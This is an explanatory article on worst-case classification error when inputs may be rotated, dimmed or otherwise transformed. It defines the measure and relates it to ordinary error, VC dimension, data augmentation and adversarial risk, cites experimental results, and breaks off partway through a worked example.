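# Worst-case classification error when inputs may be transformed: definition, relation to ordinary error, invariance and distributional robustness

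## What is classification error, and what does it mean to transform an input?

Classification means assigning each input to one of a fixed set of categories, for example matching a photograph to the animal it shows or a scanned digit to a number from 0 to 9. In machine learning, a program learns a rule for doing this from examples that people have already sorted. The rule is usually measured by how often it errs on new inputs of the same kind. A stricter measure, worst-case risk, is how often the rule errs when an adversary may first alter each new input in whichever permitted way does the most harm, such as rotating the photograph or reducing its contrast. The ordinary notion of error comes from statistical learning theory, and the idea of a set of permitted alterations has long been used in training image classifiers.

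### Ordinary risk and training error

An *example* is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is its *label*, the correct category. A *classifier* h is a function that takes an input and returns a label. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) illustrates this with a newcomer to an island who has to work out which papayas taste good. The input is a papaya's colour and softness, the label is "tasty" or "not tasty", and the training data are the papayas the newcomer has already eaten. The classifier is the rule the newcomer applies at the market.

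The theory assumes that the training examples are pairs (x, y) drawn independently from a probability distribution D, which the learner never sees. The input x need not determine the label y. Two papayas of the same colour and softness may taste different, in which case even the best possible classifier sometimes errs.

The *0-1 loss* of h on an example is 0 if h(x) = y and 1 otherwise, so every mistake costs the same and the classifier's confidence plays no part. *Ordinary risk* is the expected 0-1 loss on a fresh example:

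R(h) = E[loss of h on (x, y)] = P(h(x) ≠ y).

The second equality holds because the expectation of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it equals 1. Accuracy is 1 − R(h).

Computing R(h) exactly requires knowing D, but the learner can compute the *empirical risk*, or training error, which is the fraction of training examples that h gets wrong. Training error can be much lower than the risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a classifier that memorises the training examples, returns the stored labels for those, and answers "not tasty" for everything else. In their example, half of all papayas are tasty, spread evenly over a region of colours and softnesses. The classifier has a training error of zero but a risk of 1/2, no better than random guessing. This failure is called *overfitting*. To guard against it, practitioners estimate R(h) on a test set of examples kept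 out of training. With 10,000 test examples and a true risk of 1%, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

### Two meanings of "generalisation error"

The term "generalisation error" has two meanings in the literature. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use it as a synonym for risk, as does *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025). *The Method of Gaps* (2024) uses it for the expected difference between error on fresh data and error on the training sample.

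For the memorising classifier, both quantities equal 1/2 because its training error is zero. *Learning Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds from Optimization* (2022) gives an example where they differ. An untrained neural network does about equally badly on the training and test sets, so the difference between the two errors is small while the risk is very large. It is safer to call the risk R(h) the *generalisation error* and the difference between risk and training error the *generalisation gap*. Many theorems bound only the gap, so the training error must be added to get a bound on the risk.

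### Hypothesis classes and VC dimension

The memorising classifier could be chosen because nothing restricted the choice of rule. A *hypothesis class* H is the set of classifiers from which a learning method may choose, and the designer fixes it before looking at the data. H might contain every rule of the form "tasty if colour and softness fall inside this rectangle", or every function that a particular neural network can compute as its weights vary. *Empirical risk minimisation* means picking a member of H with the lowest training error.

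When H is finite, a short argument from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows why the restriction helps. Suppose some member of H never errs. Empirical risk minimisation then returns a classifier with no training errors, but its true risk may still exceed some tolerance ε. Any one classifier with risk above ε labels all m independent training examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H has at most |H| such classifiers, so the probability that any of them makes no training errors is at most |H|e^(−εm). So log(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep the risk at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 classifiers, a tolerance of 5% and a failure probability of 1%, 231 examples are enough.

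The number of classifiers in a class doesn't determine how many examples are needed, though. For example, a threshold classifier on a line answers 1 for numbers below some cut-off a and 0 for the rest. There are infinitely many such classifiers, so the bound above is useless. But the examples quickly narrow down the cut-off, because it must lie between the largest example with label 1 and the smallest with label 0. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that log(2/δ)/ε examples suffice. For the same tolerance and failure probability, that is 106 examples, fewer than the bound required for the finite class.

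The important quantity is the number of different labellings the class can produce on a given set of inputs. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every possible way of labelling them 0 or 1, some member of the class produces that labelling. The *VC dimension* (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Thresholds shatter any single point, since the cut-off can go on either side of it. They cannot shatter two points, because a threshold that gives 0 to the smaller number must also give 0 to the larger one, which rules out the labelling (0, 1). So thresholds have VC dimension 1. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, and axis-parallel rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. In these cases the dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention a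 family of sine-based classifiers with one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

For two-label problems with 0-1 loss, finite VC dimension is exactly the condition under which enough data will bring empirical risk minimisation close to the best classifier in H, whatever the distribution D. The dimension also controls how much data that takes. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, derives a bound on the largest generalisation gap anywhere in H. For a class of dimension d and m training examples, with m at least d, the expected value of that gap is at most

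√( (2d/m) · (log m + 1 − log d) ).

For thresholds and 10,000 examples, this bound is about 4.5 percentage points. When d equals m, it is √2, which is uninformative because two error rates can't differ by more than 1.

VC bounds are often worthless for large neural networks. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, studied a simplified version of the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. They proved that with depth L, W weights and inputs of length T, the VC dimension is at most of order LW·log(TW), and that some such networks nearly reach this bound. The dimension can therefore exceed the number of weights, which in a modern network may well exceed the number of training examples. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that bounds of this type can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training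 data perfectly. A guarantee based on VC dimension must hold for every data distribution, and a network may do far better on the particular distribution where it is used.

### Transformation families

Everything so far concerns inputs exactly as D supplies them. A *transformation* a is a function that turns one input into another, and a *transformation family* A is the set of transformations that may act on an input before the classifier sees it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, work with three families for images:

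- **Rotation:** clockwise turns of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees.
- **Contrast:** with pixel values x between 0 and 1, the image x itself, the dimmed versions x/2 and x/4, the photographic negative 1 − x, and its dimmed versions (1 − x)/2 and (1 − x)/4.
- **Texture:** a Fourier transform splits the image into coarse and fine patterns, and the transformation discards every pattern finer than a cut-off. There are four cut-offs (radius 12, 10, 8 or 6, with smaller values removing more detail), plus the option of leaving the image alone.

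All three families are *finite*, with five, six and five members, so one can find the most harmful transformation of an image by running the classifier on every version. Rotation by any angle between 0 and 60 degrees would be an infinite family, so one would have to search or sample the angles and might miss the worst one.

All three also contain the *identity*, the transformation that changes nothing, so an adversary choosing from such a family can always leave the input as it was.

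A family is a *group* if it contains the identity, applying two members in succession always has the same effect as applying a single member, and every member can be undone by a member of the family. The set of all rotations is a group, and so are the 24 rotations by multiples of 15 degrees. The five rotations of Wang and colleagues are not a group, since 45 degrees followed by 60 makes 105, which is outside the set, and no member turns a rotated image back. The texture family is not a group either. Applying two cut-offs has the same effect as applying the stricter one alone, so combining members never leads outside the family, but no member can restore the detail that a cut-off has removed. The identity and the photographic negative together form a group, because taking the negative twice gives back the original. When A is a group, the inputs reachable from x make up the *orbit* of x, and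 every input belongs to exactly one orbit. On real pixel grids, rotations form a group only approximately, because a turn of 15 degrees blurs pixels together and pushes corners out of the frame, so turning the image back does not quite recover it.

A transformation is *label-preserving* if it leaves the correct label of every input unchanged. This depends on the task as well as the transformation. In digit classification, a 7 tilted by 60 degrees is still a 7, but a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. The same half turn would not change the correct label of a seashell. Wang and colleagues assume label preservation throughout their analysis and consider it necessary for training on transformed data to be useful. In one of their tests, however, they use full-circle rotations and report separately on those within 60 degrees of upright, where they think the class is highly likely to be preserved.

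A transformation that preserves labels may still change the distribution of the data. Tilting a photograph of a dog by 45 degrees keeps the label "dog", but the training data may contain few images like it, because most people hold a camera level. In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) make the stronger assumption that the transformed data have the same distribution as the original data, exactly or approximately.

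### Random augmentation

Practitioners have long tried to make up for this by training on transformed copies of their data. Chen and colleagues trace the idea back at least to Baird in 1992, who built a generator that produced randomly degraded versions of images. The technique was also used to train AlexNet, the 2012 network that did much to establish deep learning in image recognition.

In *random augmentation*, as Chen and colleagues set it out, each training step begins with a small random batch of examples. The program draws a random transformation for each example in the batch, applies it, and then adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss on the transformed copies. (The loss in training is usually a smooth stand-in for the 0-1 loss, because the 0-1 loss gives no hint of which way to move the weights.) Over many steps this amounts to minimising an average. If the draws are uniform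 over a finite family, the quantity that training reduces is

(1/n) Σᵢ (1/|A|) Σₐ L(θ; a(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, L for the loss, i runs over the n training examples and a runs over the family A.

Augmentation often lowers ordinary risk too. Chen and colleagues trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, with and without random cropping and mirror-flipping. Augmentation raised accuracy on ordinary test images, and the benefit was especially clear when they halved the training set.

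But an average can hide a consistent weakness. If a classifier misclassifies an image at one angle out of five, that image contributes 0.2 to the average error, but an adversary who can choose the angle can always make the classifier get it wrong.

### What ordinary risk leaves open

*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, points out that comparing risk with empirical risk covers only performance on the distribution the sample came from. Large models that do well on that distribution can fail dramatically after small changes in their environment.

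Ordinary and worst-case accuracy can differ widely for the same classifier. Wang and colleagues trained LeNet, a small network design from the 1990s, on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset without any augmentation. It classified 99.2% of the ordinary test digits correctly. When they counted a digit as correct only if the network read it correctly at all five rotations from 0 to 60 degrees, accuracy fell to 28.9%. Since the upright digit is one of the five versions, the network read about 70 of every 100 digits correctly upright but misread them at some tilt. These figures don't indicate how current image models behave, because LeNet is a very old design and had seen no tilted digits in training.

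A model may classify a photograph correctly but misclassify it when it is tilted. R(h) would be the same whether this happened on none of the model's inputs or on most of them, so it doesn't measure how often a correct answer stays correct under the most damaging transformation in A.

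## How is worst-case error under transformations defined?

Worst-case risk fills this gap by scoring each input on its most harmful version. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*, an early version of their 2022 paper, state the definition. For a classifier h and a transformation family A, it is

R_A(h) = E[ max over a in A of 1[h(a(x)) ≠ y] ].

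The symbol 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The expectation runs over examples (x, y) from D.

In the formula, the classifier h is fixed first. D then produces an example (x, y), and an adversary who knows h, x and y picks one transformation a from A. Finally, h labels a(x), and the answer counts as an error if it differs from y. The adversary may pick a different transformation for every example. Wang and colleagues write a ~ A under the maximum, which usually means a random draw, but here the adversary chooses a to maximize the error.

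The quantity inside the maximum is always 0 or 1, so the maximum is 1 exactly when at least one transformation in A makes h misclassify the input. R_A(h) is therefore the probability that this happens. The *robust accuracy*, 1 − R_A(h), is the probability that h classifies the input correctly under every transformation in A.

When labels are noisy, the worst-case error depends on whether the adversary knows y. Suppose half of all papayas of a certain colour are tasty, and that h calls this colour "tasty" but calls a slightly altered version of it "not tasty". An adversary who sees only the colour causes an error half the time, whatever they do. The adversary in the formula also knows whether each papaya is tasty, and so can cause an error every time by altering the colour of only the tasty ones.

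The formula compares h(a(x)) with y, the label of the original input. If the transformations are label-preserving, then y is also the correct label of a(x). Otherwise the formula counts correct answers as errors. For example, if A includes a half turn, a digit reader that answers "9" when shown an upside-down 6 is counted as wrong. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that even the true labelling rule can have positive risk under this kind of definition. One could instead compare h(a(x)) with the correct label of a(x), but an example (x, y) doesn't supply that label, so this version can't be written as a loss that depends only on h, x and y.

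Another alternative is the instability rate, which measures how often a transformation a can make h(a(x)) differ from h(x), without using the label y. *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* (2020) calls it prediction-change risk. A classifier that gives every input the same answer has an instability rate of 0, however often it is wrong.

### Perturbation sets

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Papers on the subject often start from a *perturbation set* U(x), the set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. For a classifier h and an input x with label y, Ashtiani and colleagues set the loss to 1 if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and to 0 otherwise. They assume that x is always in U(x).

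A transformation family A gives such a set, U(x) = {a(x) : a in A}. Choosing a transformation a is the same as choosing the point a(x) in U(x), so the expected worst-case loss over U(x) is R_A(h). For the five rotations used by Wang and colleagues, U(x) consists of five images. When A is a group, U(x) is the orbit of x.

Perturbation sets can also be converted into a set of transformations. Suppose each U(x) contains x, and let A be the set of all functions that send every input to some member of its perturbation set. For any z in U(x), A contains a function that sends x to z and leaves all other inputs unchanged, so the adversary has exactly the same options as before. In the most common case, U(x) is the ball of all points within distance r of x, and A can be replaced by the simpler set of transformations that each add a fixed vector of length at most r.

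### One transformation for every input

Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, study a weaker adversary, who must choose one transformation before seeing any test inputs. The error rate when the same transformation a is applied to every input is r(a) = P(h(a(x)) ≠ y). The *fixed-transformation risk* is the largest r(a) over A. Unlike in R_A(h), the maximum is outside the expectation. The *average transformation risk* has no adversary. It is the mean of r(a) when a is drawn at random from A, independently of the example.

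A small example shows how worst-case risk differs from the others. Suppose the only possible inputs are a photograph of a cat facing left and its mirror image. Each has probability 1/2 and the correct label "cat". The family of transformations contains the identity and the mirror flip. The classifier answers "cat" when the animal faces left and "dog" when it faces right.

| Transformation | Original faces left | Original faces right | Error rate |
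|---|---|---|---|
| Identity for both | correct | wrong | 1/2 |
| Flip for both | wrong | correct | 1/2 |
| Worst choice for each | wrong | wrong | 1 |

Ordinary risk is the error rate in the first row, 1/2. Fixed-transformation risk is the larger of the first two error rates and average transformation risk is their mean, so both are also 1/2. Worst-case risk is 1, because the adversary flips the left-facing cat and leaves the right-facing one unchanged.

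### How far apart the risks can be

The three risks always come in the same order:

average ≤ fixed-transformation ≤ worst-case.

The first inequality holds because a mean of the rates r(a) can't exceed the largest of them. The second holds because, on every example, the loss under any single transformation a in A is at most the loss under the worst member of A. Taking expectations gives r(a) ≤ R_A(h) for every a in A, including the one with the largest error rate.

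If A has k members, there is also a bound in the other direction. The maximum of k numbers that are each 0 or 1 is at most their sum. Taking expectations again,

R_A(h) ≤ r(a₁) + … + r(aₖ) ≤ k × (fixed-transformation risk).

When the random draws are uniform, the middle sum equals k times the average transformation risk, so R_A(h) is at most k times that average risk.

Wang and colleagues trained a LeNet network on upright digits. It had an ordinary error of 0.8% and a worst-case error of 71.1% over five rotations, so by the bound, its error rates at the five rotations must add up to at least 71.1%. The upright digits contribute only 0.8 points, so the other four rates average at least about 17.6%, and at least one of those rotations, applied to every digit, would make the network misread that share or more.

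The factor k can't be improved. In the cat example, k is 2 and worst-case risk is twice the fixed-transformation risk. An example for larger k has k equally likely inputs with the same label, evenly spaced around a circle. A consists of the k rotations that map this set of points onto itself, and the classifier errs at only one of the points. Each rotation moves exactly one input to that point, so every r(a) is 1/k. The adversary can rotate any input to that point, so worst-case risk is 1.

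With infinitely many transformations, no such bound exists. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a circle, A contains every rotation, and the classifier errs on an arc covering 1% of the circle. Then the fixed-transformation risk is 1%, but the worst-case risk is 100%.

Fixed-transformation risk also depends on more than the perturbation sets. Suppose we add two transformations to the family in the cat example, one that makes every cat face left and one that makes every cat face right. Neither changes the perturbation set of any photograph, so worst-case risk stays at 1. But making every cat face right causes an error on both photographs, so fixed-transformation risk rises from 1/2 to 1.

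If the family is rich enough, a single function can specify the adversary's move for every input, so having to commit to one in advance weakens the adversary little or not at all. Some theorists define adversarial risk this way. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) surveys the competing definitions, including one that puts the maximum outside the expectation but lets the adversary choose among functions that move each input by at most a distance ε. The adversary chooses a separate function for each label, so its moves can still depend on y. The paper gives conditions under which this definition agrees with the one that has the maximum inside the expectation.

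### Which threats each risk describes

Worst-case risk is a suitable measure when an attacker can see the input and adapt to it. For example, a spammer can try many respellings of a message and send one that gets past the filter. But a spammer who can't test messages against the filter will sometimes miss a respelling that would have worked, so R_A(h) will be higher than the actual error rate.

Fixed-transformation risk suits attacks that someone prepares once and uses on every input. Montasser and colleagues mention attack prompts for large language models and adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to mislead an image classifier when they appear in the picture. In both cases the attacker can prepare the attack before seeing the inputs it will be used on.

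A permanent fault in a camera, such as a crooked mount, also fits this description, since it affects every picture in the same way. In a fleet of cameras with different faults, the overall error rate is a weighted average of the rates r(a), so it can't exceed the fixed-transformation risk. This holds only if the fault is independent of what the camera sees. If the cameras that underexpose their pictures are the ones installed in dark tunnels, the error rate can be higher than the fixed-transformation risk. It still can't exceed R_A(h), which allows the transformation to depend on the input in any way.

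Average transformation risk describes harmless variation, such as the angles at which people happen to hold their phones. Using it requires knowing how common each angle is, whereas R_A(h) requires only the range of possible angles.

### Estimating worst-case risk on a test set

With a finite family and n labelled test examples, the estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ max over a in A of 1[h(a(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ].

Wang and colleagues ran this test on LeNet, counting an input as correct only if the classifier got every transformed copy right. For five rotations and the 10,000 test digits of MNIST, this takes 50,000 classifications. The same classifications are enough to estimate the other risks. The error rate for each rotation estimates r(a), and the largest and mean of these rates estimate the largest and mean of r(a).

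The sample size is still 10,000 because the five copies of each digit are not independent. LeNet's robust accuracy of 28.9% therefore has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points from the choice of test digits.

When A is infinite or very large, the classifier can no longer be run on every transformed copy of an input. Ashtiani and colleagues consider a user who can only send inputs to a classifier and read its outputs. This user needs one query to check whether the classifier gets an example wrong, but may need many more to check whether any permitted transformation would make it err. They prove that for some simple kinds of classifier, no limited number of queries is enough for the second check.

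One therefore has to search for a harmful transformation. If the search finds one, the input is vulnerable. If the search misses every harmful transformation, a vulnerable input is counted as safe, so the measured error is a lower bound on the worst-case error on the test set.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, show how large the underestimate can be. They allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. They tested networks trained in the standard way on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs), and compared several ways of choosing the transformation. The gradient search started from a random transformation and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that increased the classifier's loss fastest. The grid search tried 31 angles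 and five shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations per image.

| Choice of transformation | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One at random | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 at random | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst on the grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient search found an error of about 37%, but the true worst-case error was at least 97%. A single random transformation caused slightly more error than the gradient search did. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and shift for a few images and found many small peaks, where a search that only climbs can get stuck.

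Random sampling fails for a different reason. It often misses harmful transformations when there are few of them, as there were for most images in these tests. If 20% of the permitted transformations cause the classifier to mislabel an image, ten random draws will all miss them about 11% of the time. If only 1% do, all ten draws will miss them about 90% of the time.

A weak search can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. Engstrom and colleagues tested a second CIFAR-10 network, trained against small changes to individual pixels. Under the gradient search, its accuracy was 33.2%, far below the standard network's 62.7%. Under the grid search, its accuracy was 6.0%, higher than the standard network's 2.8%.

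Sometimes an estimate of worst-case error is clearly wrong because it is lower than the ordinary error. One ImageNet network, trained on randomly rotated and shifted images, had 65.96% accuracy on unaltered images and 66.05% under the gradient search. The adversary could leave the image unchanged, so the true robust accuracy was at most 65.96%. Including the original image in every search prevents this particular mistake.

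The grid figures are lower bounds on the worst-case error, because the grid tests only every second degree. The angles at which the ImageNet networks misclassified an image did not form one continuous range, so such an angle could lie between two tested angles that caused no error.

### Maximum, supremum and measurability

An infinite set of numbers may have no largest member. For example, the numbers below 1 get arbitrarily close to 1 without reaching it. Mathematicians then use the *supremum*, the smallest number that no member exceeds, which is 1 here. Inside the expectation in R_A(h), the supremum equals the maximum because the loss is always 0 or 1. Both are 1 if some transformation causes an error and 0 if none does.

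For fixed-transformation risk, the difference between a supremum and a maximum can matter. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the classifier errs on every number from 1 upwards, and A contains all shifts to the right by less than 1. A shift by t moves a fraction t of the inputs into the error region, so its error rate r(t) is t. The supremum of these rates is 1, but no shift in A has an error rate of 1. Montasser and colleagues therefore define the risk with a supremum.

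Infinite families raise another technical problem. The expectation in R_A(h) is defined only if the set of examples on which the adversary can succeed is *measurable*, meaning that D assigns it a probability. For inputs that are lists of real numbers, the measurable sets are usually taken to be the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by repeatedly taking complements and countable unions. If A is finite or countable, and h and every a in A are measurable functions, then each a causes errors on a measurable set of examples. The adversary succeeds on the union of these sets, which is therefore also measurable.

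An uncountable union of measurable sets may not be measurable. Suppose the adversary can move an input by up to ε in any direction. Pydi and Jog show that even if the classifier errs on a Borel set, the set of inputs the adversary can move into it need not be Borel. According to *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022), such examples exist for every positive ε and in every dimension above one.

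There are several ways to repair the definition:

- **Enlarge the class of measurable sets.** The *universally measurable* sets include all the Borel sets, and every probability distribution on the Borel sets extends to them in exactly one way. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) proves that if a set is universally measurable, so is the set of points from which an adversary with budget ε can reach it.
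- **Restrict the loss.** *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) shows that the risk is well defined if the loss is upper semi-continuous. For 0-1 loss, this means that the inputs on which the classifier errs form a closed set.
- **Restrict the perturbation sets.** Ashtiani and colleagues give a condition that is enough to make the loss measurable: every U(x) is open, and z lies in U(x) exactly when x lies in U(z). The adversary then succeeds from precisely those points that belong to U(z) for some misclassified z. This is a union of open sets, and any union of open sets is open, so it is measurable.

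Measurability problems don't affect measurements on actual images. A digital image of a given size has finitely many pixels, each with finitely many possible values, so there are only finitely many such images and every set of them is measurable. Pydi and Jog accept that ignoring measurability may be harmless in applied research, but note that doing so has led to incorrect proofs in theoretical work.

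### Origins of the definition

Wang and colleagues present their formula as an established definition, and its central idea is much older. In *Convex Learning with Invariances* (2007), Teo, Globerson and colleagues defined the worst-case loss of a prediction rule on an example as the supremum of its loss over a set of permitted transformations. With the 0-1 loss, which they used in their experiments, this is the quantity inside the expectation in R_A(h). To train classifiers, they minimised a convex upper bound on the worst-case loss because the bound is easier to optimise.

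Their version generalized R_A(h) in two ways. The loss could depend on the transformation, so a mistake on an extremely overexposed photograph might count for less. The permitted transformations could also depend on the label, because a mirrored 0 or 8 is still the same digit but a mirrored 2 is not. They tested the method on handwritten digits with 20 transformations, and on spam with transformations that multiplied the counts of a limited number of words by factors within a fixed range. There were too many spam transformations to enumerate, but the problem was simple enough for a fast algorithm to find the worst one for each message.

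Fawzi, Samulowitz and colleagues applied the idea to neural networks in *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Image Classification* (2016). For each training image, they looked for the rotation, shift or other affine transformation that gave the highest loss under the current network. They limited the size of the transformation so that the label would stay the same. They maximised a smooth training loss instead of the 0-1 loss, and could solve the problem only approximately. They used the worst-case transformations to choose training data, and evaluated the resulting networks by ordinary test error and a separate invariance score.

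Research on adversarial examples arrived at the same formula with a different kind of perturbation set. Most of it let the adversary change pixel values slightly, on the grounds that images with nearly equal pixels look alike. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that images can also look alike when their pixels differ. A slightly rotated image looks almost the same to a person, although many of its pixels have changed a great deal. They used rotations and shifts instead of small pixel changes, and the error rates from their grid search are estimates of R_A(h) for that family.

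## When does it bound ordinary error from above, and how tight is the bound?

If the adversary is free to leave an input alone, the worst case can't be better than the ordinary case. When A contains the identity, every example satisfies

1[h(x) ≠ y] ≤ max over a in A of 1[h(a(x)) ≠ y],

because the left side is one of the numbers over which the right side takes its maximum. Taking expectations gives R(h) ≤ R_A(h).

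The proof requires only that A contain the identity, so the bound holds for every classifier and every distribution D, with noisy or clean labels, even if some transformations change the correct label. Wang and colleagues present the inequality as a consequence of the two definitions and don't list this condition, though all three of their families satisfy it. In research on small pixel changes, the condition holds automatically because the ball of points around x includes x.

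### Families without the identity

Suppose A contains only a 90-degree rotation, and a model classifies every sideways image correctly but every upright image incorrectly, perhaps because all its training scans were sideways. The adversary can only rotate each upright image into one the model classifies correctly, so R_A(h) is 0 while R(h) is 1.

Real networks show a milder version of this. The ImageNet network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on randomly rotated and shifted images misclassified 34.0% of unaltered test images, but only 31.4% when each image underwent one random rotation and shift. The lower figure estimates the mean of the error rates r(a), so some rotation and shift, applied to every image, must give an error rate below 34.0%. A family containing only that transformation would have a worst-case risk below the ordinary risk. A likely reason is that the network was almost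 never trained on an exactly upright and centred image.

The identity is not strictly necessary, however. It is enough for A to contain one transformation a that leaves the joint distribution of inputs and labels unchanged, so that (a(x), y) has the same distribution as (x, y). Then

R(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y) = P(h(a(x)) ≠ y) = r(a) ≤ R_A(h).

For example, if every photograph of an animal is exactly as probable as its mirror image with the same label, a family containing only the mirror flip gives a valid bound. *Deep invariant networks with differentiable augmentation layers* (2022) describes an approximate form of this condition, in which a photograph of a dog is about as probable as its transformed version. The bound on R(h) needs the condition to hold for only one transformation, but theories of augmentation usually assume it for a whole group, as Chen and colleagues do. *The geometry of invariant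 learning* (2026) says that a distribution satisfying the condition for a whole group "treats every point in an orbit equally".

The bound can fail when a transformation preserves the distribution of inputs but not the joint distribution of inputs and labels. Suppose the only digits are 6s and 9s, equally common, and the 9s are exactly the 6s turned upside down. A half turn then leaves the distribution of images unchanged. A classifier that calls every 6 a 9 and every 9 a 6 has an ordinary risk of 1. But after a half turn, a 6 looks like a 9 and the classifier answers "6", which matches the original label. The same holds for the 9s, so if the half turn is the only member of A, R_A(h) is 0. This cannot happen if each input has a single correct label and the transformation a preserves it, because an unchanged distribution of inputs then implies an unchanged joint distribution.

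The bound weakens when the condition holds only approximately. If the probability of any event differs by at most η between the distributions of (x, y) and (a(x), y), then R(h) ≤ R_A(h) + η. For a quarter turn of ordinary photographs, η could be close to 1, because few photographs show a scene on its side.

### The exact gap

From here on, A contains the identity. If h misclassifies x, the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss are both 1. If h classifies x correctly, the ordinary loss is 0, and the worst-case loss is 1 exactly when some transformation makes h wrong. Therefore

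R_A(h) − R(h) = P(h(x) = y, and h(a(x)) ≠ y for some a in A).

The gap is the probability that h gives a correct answer that the adversary can spoil. (Without the identity, one must also subtract the probability that h is wrong on x but right on every a(x). For the model that reads only sideways images, this probability is 1.)

The gap can be anywhere from negligible to enormous. Besides LeNet on MNIST, Wang and colleagues tested ResNet18, a deeper and more recent design, on CIFAR-10. Without augmentation, the ordinary errors were 0.8% and 11.5%. The worst-case errors and the gaps, in percentage points, were:

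| Family | MNIST worst-case error | MNIST gap | CIFAR-10 worst-case error | CIFAR-10 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | 1.7% | 0.9 | 61.7% | 50.2 |
| Rotation | 71.1% | 70.3 | 84.7% | 73.2 |
| Contrast | 74.0% | 73.2 | 45.5% | 34.0 |

For texture transformations on MNIST, worst-case error is less than one percentage point above ordinary error. For the same family on CIFAR-10, it is 50 points above, presumably because recognising a small colour photograph depends more on fine detail than reading a digit does. The tightness of the bound therefore depends on the classifier and the data as well as the family of transformations.

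Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split worst-case error in the same way. They consider two labels and an adversary who can move an input by up to a distance ε. Their "natural error" is R(h). Their "boundary error" is the probability that h classifies x correctly but x lies within ε of the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer switches. These are the fragile correct answers for this adversary. Worst-case error is the sum of the two errors, so the boundary error is the gap above.

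Pixel distance to the decision boundary is a poor guide to worst-case error under rotations. Engstrom and colleagues tested an MNIST network trained to withstand small pixel changes. Its ordinary error was 1.35%, but its worst-case error under rotations and shifts was 98.8%, compared with 74.0% for a network trained in the standard way. The formula for the gap between worst-case and ordinary error still applies to such transformations, because it depends only on which inputs the adversary can reach, not on how far away they are.

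### A bound from the instability rate

If h classifies x correctly and misclassifies a(x), then a has changed its prediction. The gap is therefore at most the instability rate, written S(h) here, and

R(h) ≤ R_A(h) ≤ R(h) + S(h).

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, use this inequality for small pixel changes and call the added term the "smoothness loss". Because that term needs no labels, R(h) can be estimated from a modest labelled sample and S(h) from many more unlabelled images, which are usually far cheaper to get. The unlabelled images matter most when fragility causes most of the error. Uesato and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 network, trained against pixel changes, with 87% ordinary accuracy and 46% accuracy under attack. Of its 54% worst-case error, 41 points came from correct answers that the attack made wrong.

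R_A(h) equals R(h) when the adversary cannot make any correct answer wrong, except on a set of inputs with probability zero. The classifier need not be invariant. For example, it might label a photograph of a horse "cat" when the photograph is upright and "dog" when it is tilted. Both labels are wrong, so the change does not increase R_A(h) − R(h).

R_A(h) equals R(h) + S(h) when h correctly classifies almost every input on which its prediction is unstable. An input that is both misclassified and unstable, like the horse, counts once in R(h) and again in S(h), but only once in R_A(h). The upper bound therefore exceeds R_A(h) by exactly the probability of such inputs.

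S(h) is also a lower bound on R_A(h). If h gives different answers for x and a(x), they can't both equal y, so the adversary can cause an error either by leaving x alone or by applying a. Combining the bounds gives

max(R(h), S(h)) ≤ R_A(h) ≤ R(h) + S(h).

The right side is at most twice the left side, so R(h) and S(h) determine the worst-case risk R_A(h) to within a factor of two. If R(h) = 0, then R_A(h) = S(h). Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, give R(h) = 0 as one of two conditions for a change of prediction to be equivalent to a mistake. The other is that the altered input keeps its label. They point out that neither condition holds in general.

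### A worked case with 100 images

Suppose someone tests a classifier on 100 images in three positions: upright, tilted left and tilted right. Counting the test set as the whole population avoids any question of sampling error. The classifier's mistakes fall as follows:

| Where the classifier errs | Number of images |
|---|---|
| In all three positions | 4 |
| Upright only | 1 |
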